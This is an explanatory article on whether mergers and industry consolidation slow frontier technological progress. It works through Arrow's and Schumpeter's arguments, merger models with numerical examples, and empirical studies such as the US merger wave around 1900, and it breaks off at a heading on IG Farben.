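# Does industry consolidation slow frontier technological progress?

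## What consolidation is and how technological progress is measured

An industry consolidates when mergers, exits or government action leave it with fewer independent firms. Economists have argued for more than eighty years about whether consolidation slows technological progress or speeds it up. Competition authorities approve or block mergers partly on what they expect the merged firms to invent. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence, where a small number of companies design the specialised chips and build the most capable models.

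The two serious answers to whether consolidation slows technological progress go back to Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms do more than small ones to advance technology, because they can pay for research and expect to keep enough of the reward. Among many small firms in fierce competition, rivals would copy an invention before its inventor had earned much from it. Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because profits from the new product would mostly replace those it already earns. A firm with a secure market therefore has less incentive to improve its products.

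Neither Schumpeter nor Arrow was as one-sided as textbooks suggest. Gilbert and Melamed (2024) point out in *Antitrust For Innovation* that Schumpeter's case rested mostly on scale and much less on monopoly itself. In an earlier book, he had traced most innovations to new and typically small firms. Shapiro (2012) argues in *Competition and Innovation* that the two positions are compatible. Arrow was concerned with the profits a firm has before it innovates and Schumpeter with the profits it can hope for afterwards, and an industry can offer low profits to firms that don't innovate and high profits to those that do. But a merger tends to raise profits both before and after an invention, so neither argument alone settles its net effect on innovation.

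### How an industry comes to have fewer competitors

In a merger, two firms come under one management that decides for both. *Mergers and Investments* (Lefouili and Madio, 2025), a review of the research, treats this coordination as what distinguishes a merger from a mere fall in the number of competitors. Unlike independent firms, the owner of two laboratories has reason to consider the sales that each would take from the other. When a firm instead goes bankrupt or gives up a product line, no one need gain control of a rival, and the remaining firms stay as independent of one another as before. The failed firm's engineers, patents and customers may scatter among them.

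Governments also consolidate industries by granting one firm an exclusive franchise, nationalising several firms or pooling their work in a single national programme. American telephone service under AT&T's Bell System, a regulated monopoly for much of the twentieth century, is a well-studied example.

Firms can also stop competing without merging. In a cartel, separate companies agree to hold something back, usually output but sometimes technology. In 1969 the U.S. government accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of agreeing to delay devices that cut exhaust pollution and improvements to those devices. The case, which Gilbert and Melamed recount, ended in a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that binds firms without a trial verdict, so no court ruled on whether the carmakers had done it. In 1982 the court loosened the decree to allow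 the carmakers to do lawful research together, reasoning that air pollution and fuel efficiency were problems too big for any single manufacturer. There were respectable economic arguments for both the original decree and the 1982 change.

Mergers come in two main kinds. A horizontal merger joins competitors, such as two drug companies with rival treatments for the same disease, so it leaves the market with one fewer competitor. A vertical merger joins a supplier and its customer, such as a phone maker and the company that designs its processors. It doesn't remove a competitor, but it can give the merged firm control of something its rivals need, and the firm may then refuse to sell it to them or raise the price. Economists call this foreclosure. It can directly affect research if the firm withholds a tool or component that rival laboratories depend on. But a vertical merger can also bring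 together research skills that two separate companies would have struggled to combine by contract.

### Concentration and the index that measures it

Consolidation is the process by which a market becomes more concentrated, and concentration is how much of the market the largest firms hold at a given moment. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percent. The index runs from near zero for a market of very many small firms to 10,000 (100²) for a monopoly.

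If four firms each have a 25 percent share, the index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If two of them merge and keep all their customers, the shares become 50, 25 and 25, and the index rises to 2,500 + 625 + 625, or 3,750. In general, a merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², which simplifies to 2*ab*. Here that is 2 × 25 × 25, or 1,250. If one of the four firms instead goes bankrupt and the other three split its customers evenly, the index rises only to about 3,333.

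According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), American officials generally treat a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated and presume that a merger adding more than 100 points to such a market is likely to enhance market power. The market with four equal firms was above 1,800 points before any merger. By the 2*ab* rule, a company with half of a market adds more than 100 points by buying any rival with more than 1 percent.

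The index summarizes current sales well but is a poor guide to which firms might invent something. If one of the four firms brings out a much better product and takes 70 percent of sales, leaving 10 percent to each of the others, the index rises from 2,500 to 5,200 although the number of firms is the same. If the four form a cartel, it stays at 2,500 although they now act partly as one. A vertical merger does not change it either, nor does the purchase of a start-up with a brilliant prototype and no sales, because 2 × *a* × 0 is zero.

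Acquisitions of start-ups matter most for technology, because the most dangerous future rival may not have a product on the market yet. Martinez Cillero, Napolitano and colleagues (2026) studied acquisitions of technology companies and concluded that the traditional measures may miss part of the risk that large technology firms pose to competition. The Brussels Times (2026) reported in *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* that the EU's new merger guidelines, which apply to deals notified from January 2027, include its first guidance on killer acquisitions. In a killer acquisition, a company buys another to end a project that would compete with its own products.

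### The frontier, the price and the spread

People use "technological progress" to mean three things that can change independently: improvement in the best existing version of a technology (frontier progress), what buyers pay for it (price), and how many people or firms use it (spread). The usual definition of innovation combines these. Gilbert and Melamed, for example, count a new product or process as an innovation only once it is in active use.

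Prices can fall and access can widen without any advance at the technological frontier. When a drug patent expires, other manufacturers start to sell copies, the price drops, and more patients get the drug, but the best available treatment is the same as before.

A monopoly can produce the same separation in the other direction. A monopolist usually gains by charging more and selling less, so prices soon rise and fewer people buy the product. But the best product may still improve at the old pace if the company keeps funding its laboratories, either out of its high margin or because it fears a newcomer. A firm can also do the opposite, making its current product cheaper every year while quietly shelving the successor.

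Mergers between mobile telephone operators can affect price, investment and coverage differently, so each needs to be assessed separately. In the studies that Lefouili and Madio review, Genakos and colleagues estimated that an average merger taking a country from four operators to three would raise customers' bills by about 16 percent and investment per operator by about 19 percent, but they found no clear effect on total investment. Lin and colleagues simulated a merger of T-Mobile and Sprint in the United States and found that operators would bring 4G networks to fewer local markets. None of these results measures progress at the technological frontier, because operators mostly buy their equipment from other companies, which do much of the work of advancing that frontier.

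Competition authorities use the rule of thumb that, in concentrated markets, fewer firms tend to mean higher prices. Haucap and Stiebale (2023), in *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions*, stress that theory offers no equally reliable rule for innovation. In a 2026 study for EU officials, the consultancy Oxera separated a merger's effects on today's market from its effects on future innovation, investment and entry. It found that the future effects may either amplify or offset the present ones, so a merger that raised prices did not necessarily slow frontier technological progress.

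### What researchers count

Researchers can't directly observe how fast frontier technology advances, so they count things that should move with the pace of progress, either inputs to invention or its results. All of the usual measures can be misleading.

Research spending is the easiest measure to find, because many companies report it in their accounts. But spending is an input to research, so it can fall without reducing discoveries. Two merged laboratories that had been running the same experiment, for example, can drop the duplicate and discover just as much. Researchers often divide spending by revenue to get research intensity, which can fall even when spending does not. A company that spends $100 million on research and has revenue of $1 billion has an intensity of 10 percent. If its revenue grows to $1.25 billion and its research spending stays the same, its intensity falls to 8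 percent.

Patents measure results more directly, since each one covers something that an examiner accepted as new. But in many industries, as Gilbert and Melamed note, companies do not find patents the most effective way to profit from an invention. They may rely on secrecy or on being first to market. If a merged company decides to file fewer patent applications, its patent count will fall even if it invents as much as before.

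Most patents also turn out to be worth little, so researchers weight each one by how often applicants and examiners cite it in later patents. But citations take years to build up. The patents that matter for judging a merger are those filed after it, and they will look unimportant unless researchers compare them only with patents of the same age.

Drug approvals are even closer to what people care about, but a drug commonly takes a decade or more to get from the laboratory to regulatory approval. The approvals a company wins in the first years after a merger therefore mostly reflect choices managers made before it.

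Engineers can directly measure some qualities of products, such as the capacity of a disk drive or the speed of a processor. These measurements are the most direct evidence of frontier progress, provided engineers choose the right qualities to measure. The clock speed of personal-computer processors levelled off in the mid-2000s, as manufacturers turned to putting several processing cores on one chip. Anyone who tracked only clock speed would have missed the chips' continued improvement.

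In AI, many researchers track compute, the computing capacity companies use to develop and run models. Compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore overstate the slowdown in AI progress if better methods made up part of the difference.

### Which way the cause runs

If a researcher finds that the most concentrated industries improve fastest, the progress may have caused the concentration. For example, one firm may invent something much better and attract customers until its rivals shrink or leave. Shapiro notes that companies behind major innovations often end up with large market shares, so market structure is as much a result of innovation as a cause of it.

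Another possibility is that rising development costs cause consolidation. An industry that earns $4 billion a year before research costs, shared equally among its firms, can support four firms if staying at the frontier costs each one $1 billion a year. If the next generation of the technology raises that cost to $2 billion, the industry can support only two. Firms will merge or drop out, so concentration will rise while each remaining firm spends more on research. Yet forcing firms in the same industry to merge five years earlier might have done nothing for progress, or harmed it.

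The bias can also make consolidation look worse than it is. Companies often merge because they are running short of new products, and such companies would probably have slowed down anyway. Danzon and colleagues studied drug and biotechnology mergers between 1988 and 2001. According to Lefouili and Madio, merged firms' research spending at first appeared to grow more slowly than that of other firms, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how likely each firm had been to merge.

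To deal with this, economists rely mainly on two research designs. The more common one compares firms before and after a merger with a control group of similar firms that did not merge. Suppose merging firms filed 100 patents a year before the deal and 80 a year afterward, while similar firms went from 100 to 90. The merging firms lost 20, but 10 of those look like a general decline that the merger did not cause, so the estimated effect is a loss of 10 patents a year. Joel Stiebale and Florian Szücs used this design in a study that the European Commission published in September 2026. They linked merging firms and their rivals from the Commission's case files to patent records and company accounts, then followed them year by year against matched control groups.

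The method works only if the merging firms would otherwise have followed the same path as the comparison firms, which nobody can check directly. Close rivals make a poor control group because a merger changes their prospects too. Authorities also tend to block or alter the most worrying mergers, so the deals left to study are the milder ones, and no choice of controls can correct for this. Few researchers have data that run long enough to catch effects on innovation, which may take many years to show.

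The other design is a simulated counterfactual. Researchers write equations for how customers choose and how firms set prices, spend on research, and enter and leave the market. They fit the equations to the industry's history, then change one thing, such as blocking a merger that took place, and compute what would have followed. They can also use this method to study mergers that never happened, and it is the only option when an industry's leading firms have never merged. The results are reliable only if the equations describe the industry well.

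The two designs sometimes give different results, even for the same industry. Igami and Uetake fitted a model to the makers of hard disk drives between 1996 and 2016 and found that losing a competitor never strengthened the incentive to innovate, and weakened it badly when few were left. Bennato and colleagues studied the same industry's consolidation from five makers to three and found that research spending, patents and new products rose at some of the merging firms, with mixed results at others. Haucap and Stiebale report both findings. The two may not contradict each other outright, since particular mergers can turn out better than the typical effect a model estimates, but reading only one would give a reader the wrong degree of confidence.

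## How market power changes the incentive to innovate

The hard-disk studies recorded what firms did as their rivals disappeared. A firm's incentive to do research in that position depends on how much better off it would be with an invention than without it. A single made-up market can show most of what economists have worked out about this incentive.

Suppose buyers would take 100 units a year of a product if it were free, and one unit fewer for every dollar on the price. Then P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number sold. Each unit costs $60 to make, and an invention would cut that cost to $50.

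### A secure monopolist gains less than a newcomer

A monopolist facing these buyers earns the most by charging a price halfway between its unit cost and $100. Before the invention, it charges $80, sells 20 units and makes $20 on each, for a profit of $400 a year. With the invention, it charges $75, sells 25 units and makes $25 on each, for a profit of $625, so the invention is worth $225 a year to it.

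Now suppose that many firms make the product, so competition holds the price at $60 and nobody earns a profit. One firm patents the cheaper method. It would like to charge $75 too, but its rivals can still sell at $60 by the old method. So it sells 40 units at just under $60 and makes about $10 on each, which raises its profit from nothing to about $400 a year.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, proved that a monopolist always gains less from a cost-saving invention than a competitive inventor does when unit costs are constant and buyers take less at higher prices. Economists now call the cause the replacement effect, because $400 of the monopolist's $625 profit only replaces profit it already earned. The monopolist also sells fewer units, so it applies the saving to less output, and Arrow's proof relies on this. The monopolist's gain must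 be less than the saving on its new output, here $10 × 25 = $250, while the competitive inventor collects the saving on all 40 units, or $400.

If the invention instead cut the unit cost to $10, the best price would be $55, and the old method, at $60, would no longer limit what the inventor could charge. The inventor in the competitive market would earn $2,025 a year, and the monopolist would gain $1,625. The $400 gap equals the monopolist's entire old profit, which is the largest the gap can be. But the inventor's gain is now only 1.25 times the monopolist's, compared with 1.8 times for the smaller invention and almost twice for one that saves a single dollar. A secure monopoly therefore weakens the incentive for small, steady improvements proportionally more than for large ones.

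Arrow also thought the competitive inventor's reward was too small. If everyone could use the $50 method at cost, buyers would gain $450 a year, but the inventor collects $400. For the $10 method, buyers would gain $3,250 and the inventor collects $2,025. He thought private firms in either kind of market would do too little research, with the largest shortfall for major inventions.

### When a rival could get there first

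Arrow's monopolist is protected by barriers to entry. Arrow considered a firm closer to a competitive one if its dominance came from an earlier invention and newcomers could enter its market with inventions of their own. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery examined this second kind of firm in 1982 and reached a very different result.

Now suppose the monopolist has one potential rival, which cannot use the old method but could enter the market with the new one. If the rival got the invention, it would sell 40 units at just under $60 and earn $400, and the monopolist, with its cost of $60, would earn nothing. If the monopolist got it, the monopolist would earn $625. The monopolist would therefore outbid the rival for the patent. This is the pre-emption effect. It arises because a market with one seller yields more total profit than a market with two, and the incumbent would lose that extra profit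 if the rival entered.

Arrow assumes that a monopolist that does not invent keeps its $400, while Gilbert and Newbery assume that it loses everything. For cases in between, let *p* be the chance that the rival gets the invention if the monopolist does not. Without the invention, the monopolist expects 400 × (1 − *p*), so the invention is worth 625 − 400 × (1 − *p*) = 225 + 400*p* to the monopolist. This is more than the $400 it is worth to the rival when *p* is above about 44 percent.

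The incumbent's incentive to innovate therefore depends mainly on whether a rival could plausibly innovate first. A merger that removes the last serious challenger pushes *p* towards zero, and the incentive can fall from $625 to $225. Removing a firm that was never going to succeed has almost no effect on the incentive, however large that firm's current sales.

But pre-emption doesn't always advance the technology. Suppose the rival is about to get a method that costs $70 a unit, worse than the monopolist's own. The rival's entry would force the monopolist to lower its price from $80 to just under $70, cutting its profit from $400 to $300. To avoid that loss, the monopolist would pay up to $100 a year for a patent it would never use, and the same motive drives killer acquisitions.

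Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that research is certain to succeed, so whoever spends the most gets the patent. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made success uncertain and found instead that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds, so extra research on its part ends that profit sooner, while the challenger has no such profit to lose. Reinganum concluded that persistent monopoly was much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggested.

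A separate objection, from Salant's (1982) *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, is that Gilbert and Newbery implicitly ruled out the sale of patents. If firms can sell patents, the entrant wins the race whenever it is better at research. In the worked example, it could then sell the patent to the monopolist for between $400 and $625, leaving both better off. Buyers would still face a monopolist, but the more capable laboratory would develop the technology. Together, these objections confine Gilbert and Newbery's result to cases where more money reliably buys an earlier finish and the winner keeps the patent.

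### Copying, spillovers and business stealing

The inventor in these examples keeps everything the patent can earn, but few real inventors do. Economists call the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep its appropriability. If rivals copy the $50 method on the first day, the price falls to $50 and the inventor earns nothing. If copying takes them three years, the inventor earns $1,200, which would not cover a $1,500 research project.

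Arrow doubted that any law could make knowledge fully private property. A firm that uses what it knows reveals part of it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. If an inventor finds that a certain metal resists heat, for example, a second inventor can test chemically related metals, using the first one's discovery without paying for it. The problem is worst for basic research, whose only product is information for other researchers. Arrow conceded that a monopolist might keep more of its inventions' value than a competitive firm would. He thought this was the only reason to expect monopoly to give the stronger incentive, and it still had to be weighed against the monopolist's existing profit, which weakens its incentive to innovate.

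A spillover is value that other firms receive without paying for it. Suppose a project would cost a firm $130 million, earn it $100 million, and give its rival $60 million in free ideas. The firm would reject the project on its own, but an owner of both firms would count the full $160 million and go ahead.

A merger can also stop a project that an independent firm would carry out. Suppose the project costs $80 million and earns the firm $100 million, of which $40 million comes from customers it takes from the rival. An independent firm goes ahead, but an owner of both firms counts only $60 million and drops the project. Economists call the $40 million business stealing. It is a transfer between firms, so it adds nothing for society, but without it the firm would not do the project. Shapiro generalizes this into a principle he calls contestability, which holds that firms innovate when profitable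 sales will move to whoever offers the better product. Customers who rarely switch, out of loyalty or because switching is expensive, weaken that incentive even in a market with many sellers.

When two firms merge, each takes into account how its research benefits the other through spillovers and how it takes the other's sales, so the merger's effect on research depends on which is larger. Lefouili and Madio describe a 2019 model by Gilbert in which firms choose how many projects to run. Without spillovers, a merger can raise or lower research, but buyers lose either way because prices rise. When discoveries help imitators or make further inventions possible, a merger can increase research and leave buyers better off.

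### Patent races

Business stealing can also produce too much research. Glenn Loury in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, modelled rivals racing for a single patent. To illustrate with the earlier numbers, suppose the patent on the $50 method is a one-time prize of $400. A laboratory costs $90 to run and has an even chance of finding the method, whatever the others do. If several succeed, one of them gets the patent at random.

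Suppose an invention is worth $400, and each laboratory that pursues it spends $90 for an independent 50 percent chance of finding the method. Four laboratories will enter, because each then expects to win about $94, while a fifth would lower that to $78. The second laboratory raises the chance that somebody finds the method from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth $100. The third adds only $50 and the fourth $25, so two laboratories would be best for society. The four together spend $360 for an expected $375, which uses up almost all the value of the invention.

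Four competing laboratories have a 94 percent chance of finding the method. A single owner of all the laboratories, with no older product to protect, would run two of them and have a 75 percent chance. A secure monopolist, for whom the method is worth only $225, would run one and have a 50 percent chance. Consolidation would save money here but make the invention less likely. Economists can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same merger, depending on whether they are judging the efficiency of research spending or the speed of frontier progress.

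How long rivals stay in a race depends on whether a lead helps a firm win. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that in Loury's model, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead and all of them compete hard until one succeeds. In models where the outcome of research is certain, even the smallest lead lets a firm make its rival drop out and then behave like a monopolist. Most real races, including those among AI developers, fall between these two cases.

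### Firms that are level and firms that are behind

In many industries the leader changes repeatedly, unlike in a patent race, which ends with one winner. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) models an economy of many industries with two firms in each. Each invention moves a firm one step forward. Whenever a leader moves further ahead, the laggard learns to copy the leader's previous technology, so the two firms are always either level or one step apart, and the leader gains nothing from more research.

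Suppose a technological leader earns 100 and a laggard earns nothing, while two firms with equal technology earn 50 each if they collude fully and nothing if they compete fiercely. Pulling ahead of an equal rival then adds 50 to a firm's profit under collusion and 100 under fierce competition, so competition makes the firm try harder to innovate. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. Competition makes a laggard try less, because catching up immediately adds 50 to its profit under collusion and nothing under fierce competition, though it still has a chance of taking the lead later.

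The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how much of the time the firms in an industry are technologically level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so industries tend to stay level, and more competition increases innovation. When competition is strong, one of the level firms soon innovates and takes the lead, and laggards are slow to catch up. Industries then spend most of their time with one firm ahead, and more competition reduces innovation. Innovation therefore rises with competition up to a point and then falls, in an inverted U.

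Aghion and colleagues prove that this hump appears only for some values of the model's parameters. For others, innovation only rises with competition or only falls. Even where there is a hump, it can be shallow. If a leader's profit is half the industry's revenue and a laggard can catch up by copying at a rate of 0.3 per period, their formulas give 0.785 inventions per period under full collusion, 0.804 at the peak and 0.790 under the fiercest competition. The frontier moves only when one of two level firms pulls ahead. Exactly half of all inventions are of this kind, and the rest are laggards catching up, so frontier progress follows the same curve.

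"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" (Aghion et al., 2005) matches the accounts of 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994, to their US patents, weighted by citations. It measures competition as one minus the average profit margin after the cost of capital, so a score of 1 means that price equals cost. Patenting rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, the industry median, and fell as competition increased further.

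Because innovation can itself change margins, Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition caused by government policy: the Thatcher-era privatisations, the European single market and the orders of the British monopolies commission. They found a similar curve. The curve had the same shape when they measured innovation by research spending, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. As predicted, firms in more competitive industries were further apart technologically, and the hump was steeper in industries whose firms were close together.

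Aghion and colleagues later tested the mechanism in a laboratory, with volunteers acting as firms. Lefouili and Madio's review, *Market Structure and Investments* (2024), reports that more competition led volunteers who were level with their rivals to invest more and those who were behind to invest less, as the theory predicts. The review also covers a study of American manufacturers in which Hashmi found that innovation declined only slightly as competition increased.

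The inverted U is still weak evidence about mergers. Every industry in the model always has exactly two firms, and "competition" means how little they collude. Aghion and colleagues also excluded firms involved in large mergers or acquisitions from the sample they used to draw the curve. The curve peaks at a margin of about 5 percent of sales, while the secure monopolist in the worked example makes 25 percent. Shapiro objects more broadly that growth economists often treat "more competition" as easier imitation. He argues that easy imitation unsurprisingly discourages inventors, and that this finding is little help to an official deciding whether two rival laboratories should merge.

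### When two laboratories get one owner

Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017), as summarised by Lefouili and Madio, model how a merger affects identical laboratories trying to discover a new product, such as a treatment for a disease. Suppose a laboratory earns 100 if it alone succeeds, and two independent laboratories earn 30 each if both succeed. The second success is then worth 30 to the laboratory that achieves it. If one firm owned both laboratories, it might earn 110 in total from two successes, so the second would add only 10. The merged firm therefore invests less in each laboratory than the two independent firms did. Rivals outside the merger respond by doing more research, and total research falls only if the industry is concentrated enough.

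The result depends on how similar the two products are. If they suited different patients, the single owner might earn 145 from both. The second success would then add 45, more than the 30 an independent firm would gain. D'Annunzio and colleagues showed in 2025 that, without spillovers or synergies, this comparison alone determines whether a merger to monopoly raises or lowers research on new products.

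Motta and Tarantino studied research that cuts production costs, and their 2021 argument follows from the worked example. A merger raises prices, so the merged firm sells fewer units, gains less from each dollar saved per unit, and invests less. Firms outside the merger gain customers and invest more, but total investment still falls under the demand patterns that economists commonly use. Motta and Tarantino left out spillovers and synergies and assumed that every project succeeds. Baranes and Vuong kept most of these assumptions but gave the outside firm a large cost advantage from the start. Its extra investment could then outweigh the merged firm's cuts.

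Denicolò and Polo challenged a different assumption in 2018. Federico, Langus and Valletti had assumed that the merged firm would keep funding both laboratories equally, but it might prefer to close one. If two laboratories each have an independent 50 percent chance of finding the product, at least one will succeed 75 percent of the time. Both will succeed 25 percent of the time, which is wasteful for a single owner. If one laboratory with the combined budget would succeed 90 percent of the time, the merged firm should close the other, and the merger makes discovery more likely. If it would succeed only 65 percent of the time, the firm should keep both. The choice depends on how quickly extra money loses its effect within one laboratory.

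Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili, the last of whom also co-wrote the review, identify a more general exception. They compare the share of customers lost through a price rise who go to the merger partner with the share of customers won through a better product who come from the partner. If a merger's production savings leave prices unchanged, it strengthens the incentive to improve quality when the first share is larger, such as 50 percent against 30 percent, and weakens it when the second is larger. They agree with Motta and Tarantino that a merger without synergies reduces research that only cuts costs.

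Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2026), in *Mergers and R&D Investment*, explain much of the disagreement. The value of a laboratory's success depends on whether its merger partner has also succeeded. If the partner has succeeded, the laboratory is catching up and takes much of its gain from the partner, which discourages a merged firm from investing. If the partner has failed, the laboratory is breaking away. An independent firm that breaks away prompts its rival to cut prices, but a merged firm does not, so success can be worth more to the merged firm.

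Earlier researchers mostly left out one of these cases. Some assumed that a firm earns nothing if it fails to innovate, and others that projects never fail. When both cases are possible, whether a merger raises or lowers research can depend on the chance of success before the merger. Suppose the merger makes success worth 20 less to a laboratory whose partner has succeeded and 10 more to one whose partner has failed. The merger then raises research if each laboratory had less than a one-in-three chance of success, and lowers it if the chance was higher. Moraga-González and Motchenkova find this pattern in a standard model of customer choice. In the same model, they find that a merger always raises research on quality when buyers care little about price and always lowers it when they care a lot. In a different model, in which all buyers rank the products the same way, mergers raise research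 only when success was already likely.

In a 2025 model by Das and colleagues, a single owner also reaches the first breakthrough sooner than two independent firms when nobody knows at the start whether a line of research can work at all. Each independent firm is tempted to wait and learn from the other's results, while one owner of both has no reason to wait. If research is moderately expensive, however, the owner then drops the follow-up invention, which would mostly compete with the first, so the frontier may stall after its early advance.

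Synergies are the merging firms' best argument for a merger. Moraga-González and Motchenkova find that a merger always becomes more favourable to research when one laboratory's work makes the other's more productive. Sharing finished inventions increases research less reliably, because each division may wait for the other to invent. Even when a merger did increase research, buyers in single-product markets without synergies usually lost more from higher prices than they gained from the extra innovation.

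The dispute is mainly about which assumptions fit a given industry. Federico, Langus and Valletti's result requires close substitutes and research that soon runs into diminishing returns, conditions that hold in many mergers between direct rivals. The exceptions depend on particular facts, such as products that appeal to different buyers or knowledge that already leaks between the firms, and the merging firms ought to be able to show them. Until they do, it is safer to expect that a merger between two of the few firms able to make the next invention will slow research on it.

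| What matters | Consolidation should slow research when | Consolidation should speed research when |
|---|---|---|
| Threat from outside | it removes the last rival that could get there first | merged firms can mount a challenge that neither could alone |
| Business stealing | the firms' new products would take each other's customers | the products would appeal to different buyers |
| Spillovers | little knowledge passes between the firms | each firm holds back because the other would benefit for free |
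| Kind of research | it cuts the cost of a product whose output will shrink | it improves quality in ways that win few customers from the partner |
| Running the laboratories | separate attempts add much to the chance of success | one larger laboratory would do better than two small ones |
| Chance that the idea works | both firms already expect success | nobody knows, and each firm is waiting for the other to find out |

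## What studies across many industries find

Economists have used data from many industries to find out which of these conditions are common. Some studies measure how innovation changes with competition, and others follow firms that merged.

### Later tests of the inverted U

Later researchers have not reliably reproduced the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation that Aghion and colleagues found in British data. Hashmi found that American manufacturers innovated slightly less as competition rose. The inverted-U model can fit this result if one firm usually has a technological lead in American industries. But because the model can also fit a rise or an inverted U, it offers little guidance about an industry until someone has measured how close its firms are in technology.

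Haucap and Stiebale report that most studies find competition tends to increase innovation, and that the exceptions come mainly from the United States. They rely on Shu and Steinwender's survey of research on trade barriers and deregulation, which change competition from outside. Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation: The Breakup of IG Farben*, cites an earlier version of the same survey and calls its results ambiguous. Opening a market to imports also gives local firms new customers abroad and cheaper parts, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a merger.

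### What happened after ordinary mergers

In a review for the European Commission, which rules on large mergers in the EU, Haucap and Stiebale conclude that the vast majority of after-the-fact evaluations of horizontal mergers find large falls in research spending or patents. The falls tend to be largest in research-intensive industries, in markets that were already concentrated, and where merging firms worked on similar technologies. Many of these evaluations cover only drug companies, and Stiebale co-wrote some of them.

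The studies that cover many industries are more divided. Szücs found that after horizontal mergers investigated by the Commission, the acquired firms cut research spending by 7 to 10 percent a year and the buyers made smaller cuts. These mergers were probably more harmful than most, because the Commission investigates the deals that worry it.

In 2000 the US government raised the size above which firms must report a merger in advance, which freed hundreds of smaller deals from review. Morzenti compared the text of patents to identify close competitors, including small private firms, and found that mergers exempt from reporting led to 30 percent less patenting. The rule change was unrelated to any one firm's prospects, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of firms that look alike. But the result applies to deals that firms choose when they expect no scrutiny, and these may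 be worse for innovation than the average merger.

Other research found gains, including a study by Bena and Li, who reported that mergers across a broad set of industries raised innovation, with larger gains when the two firms' technologies overlapped. Entezarkheir and Moshiri followed listed American manufacturers from 1980 to 2003 and found that firms that merged later earned more citation-weighted patents, especially in the long run. They could not distinguish mergers between competitors from mergers between a supplier and its customer or between unrelated firms. Stiebale found that cross-border acquisitions raised innovation in the combined company, while domestic ones lowered it. Domestic partners are more likely to be direct rivals, so the type of merger may explain much of the disagreement among studies.

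A single merger can also bring both gains and losses. *Do Mergers Promote Innovative Activities of Firms?* (Yamauchi, 2009) found that Japanese firms whose market share rose through a merger spent more on research and applied for more patents, while the streamlining that came with the merger had a negative effect.

Nearly all these studies measure patents or spending. Haucap and Stiebale knew of no study of horizontal mergers that tested whether inventions became more or less novel, which is the question closest to frontier progress.

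### The American merger wave around 1900

Firms choose whether to merge, which complicates all these comparisons. Stahl (2010), in *Mergers and Sequential Innovation*, points out that they may merge to gain from each other's discoveries or to reduce competition in making them. To get around this problem, Creanza (2025), in *Factories of Ideas?*, studied the US mergers of 1895 to 1904, which had little to do with technology and combined more than 2,600 firms into a few hundred.

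The law had pushed firms to merge. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 to limit anticompetitive behaviour. In 1895 the Supreme Court let the Sugar Trust's consolidation stand, and in the next few years the courts struck down price-fixing agreements between separate companies. Rivals could no longer lawfully agree on prices, but they could still merge and set prices as one company. Wholesale prices had just fallen by more than 15 percent in a depression, and firms with high fixed costs and thin margins badly wanted to end the price wars. In 1898 the trade journal *Iron Age* predicted that the latest ruling would drive manufacturers "to actual consolidation".

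Creanza reconstructed 265 consolidations, of which 94 involved firms that had patented in the previous decade. For the years before 1895, Creanza treated the firms that would later merge as one company and added up their patents. Creanza compared them with moderately sized firms in the same broad technological area, weighted to match the merging firms' earlier patent counts. The two groups' patenting had moved in parallel for ten years, so the merging firms do not seem to have been about to increase their patenting sharply.

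After 1895 the consolidated firms gained about six patents a year relative to the others, roughly quadrupling their earlier rate. They also gained 0.56 breakthroughs a year, about a sixfold rise, though the true rise could be anywhere from threefold to tenfold. Creanza counts a patent as a breakthrough if it ranks in the top tenth for having text that differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

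Much of the gain came through corporate research laboratories, which were rare in 1895. By 1930, 35 percent of the consolidated firms with earlier patents had a laboratory, compared with under 3 percent of the comparison firms. Inventors within 50 kilometres of a laboratory produced about half of the extra breakthroughs. Another 30 percent came from more distant inventors whose patents went to firms with laboratories, perhaps because the laboratories helped these firms choose which inventions to buy. Inventors who moved to a firm with a laboratory became more productive than those who moved to a firm without one, which suggests that the laboratories did not simply attract better inventors.

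A large firm that buys a patent from an independent inventor raises its own patent count but not the country's. Creanza therefore also counted patents by anyone in 977 established technologies, comparing those in which the merging firms had been active with the rest. The overall effect on breakthroughs was not statistically significant. In science-based fields such as chemistry and electronics, exposure to the mergers added about 3.5 breakthroughs a year per technology, and nearly as many when Creanza left out the merged firms' own patents. Established technologies outside these fields had no gain, and new technologies outside them were 32 percent less likely to have their first breakthrough in any given year. Creanza roughly estimates that the mergers increased total breakthroughs by 13 percent from 1905 to 1940, with a 30 percent gain in science-based fields and a 7 percent loss elsewhere.

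Five makers of harvesting machines merged in 1902 to form International Harvester and end a price war. The company came to control about 90 percent of American production of grain binders and raised prices substantially. But it also patented more, receiving 48.1 patents a year compared with the five firms' combined 12.8, and in 1924 it introduced the first general-purpose tractor.

Creanza cannot separate the effect of size from that of market dominance. The merging firms were also in an unusual position. The consolidations with earlier patents joined 14 firms on average, few of which had a laboratory. The federal government paid for almost no research, and American universities lagged behind Europe's in important fields. A merger that lets small manufacturers afford their first laboratory differs from one between two companies that already run large ones.

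### The breakup of IG Farben

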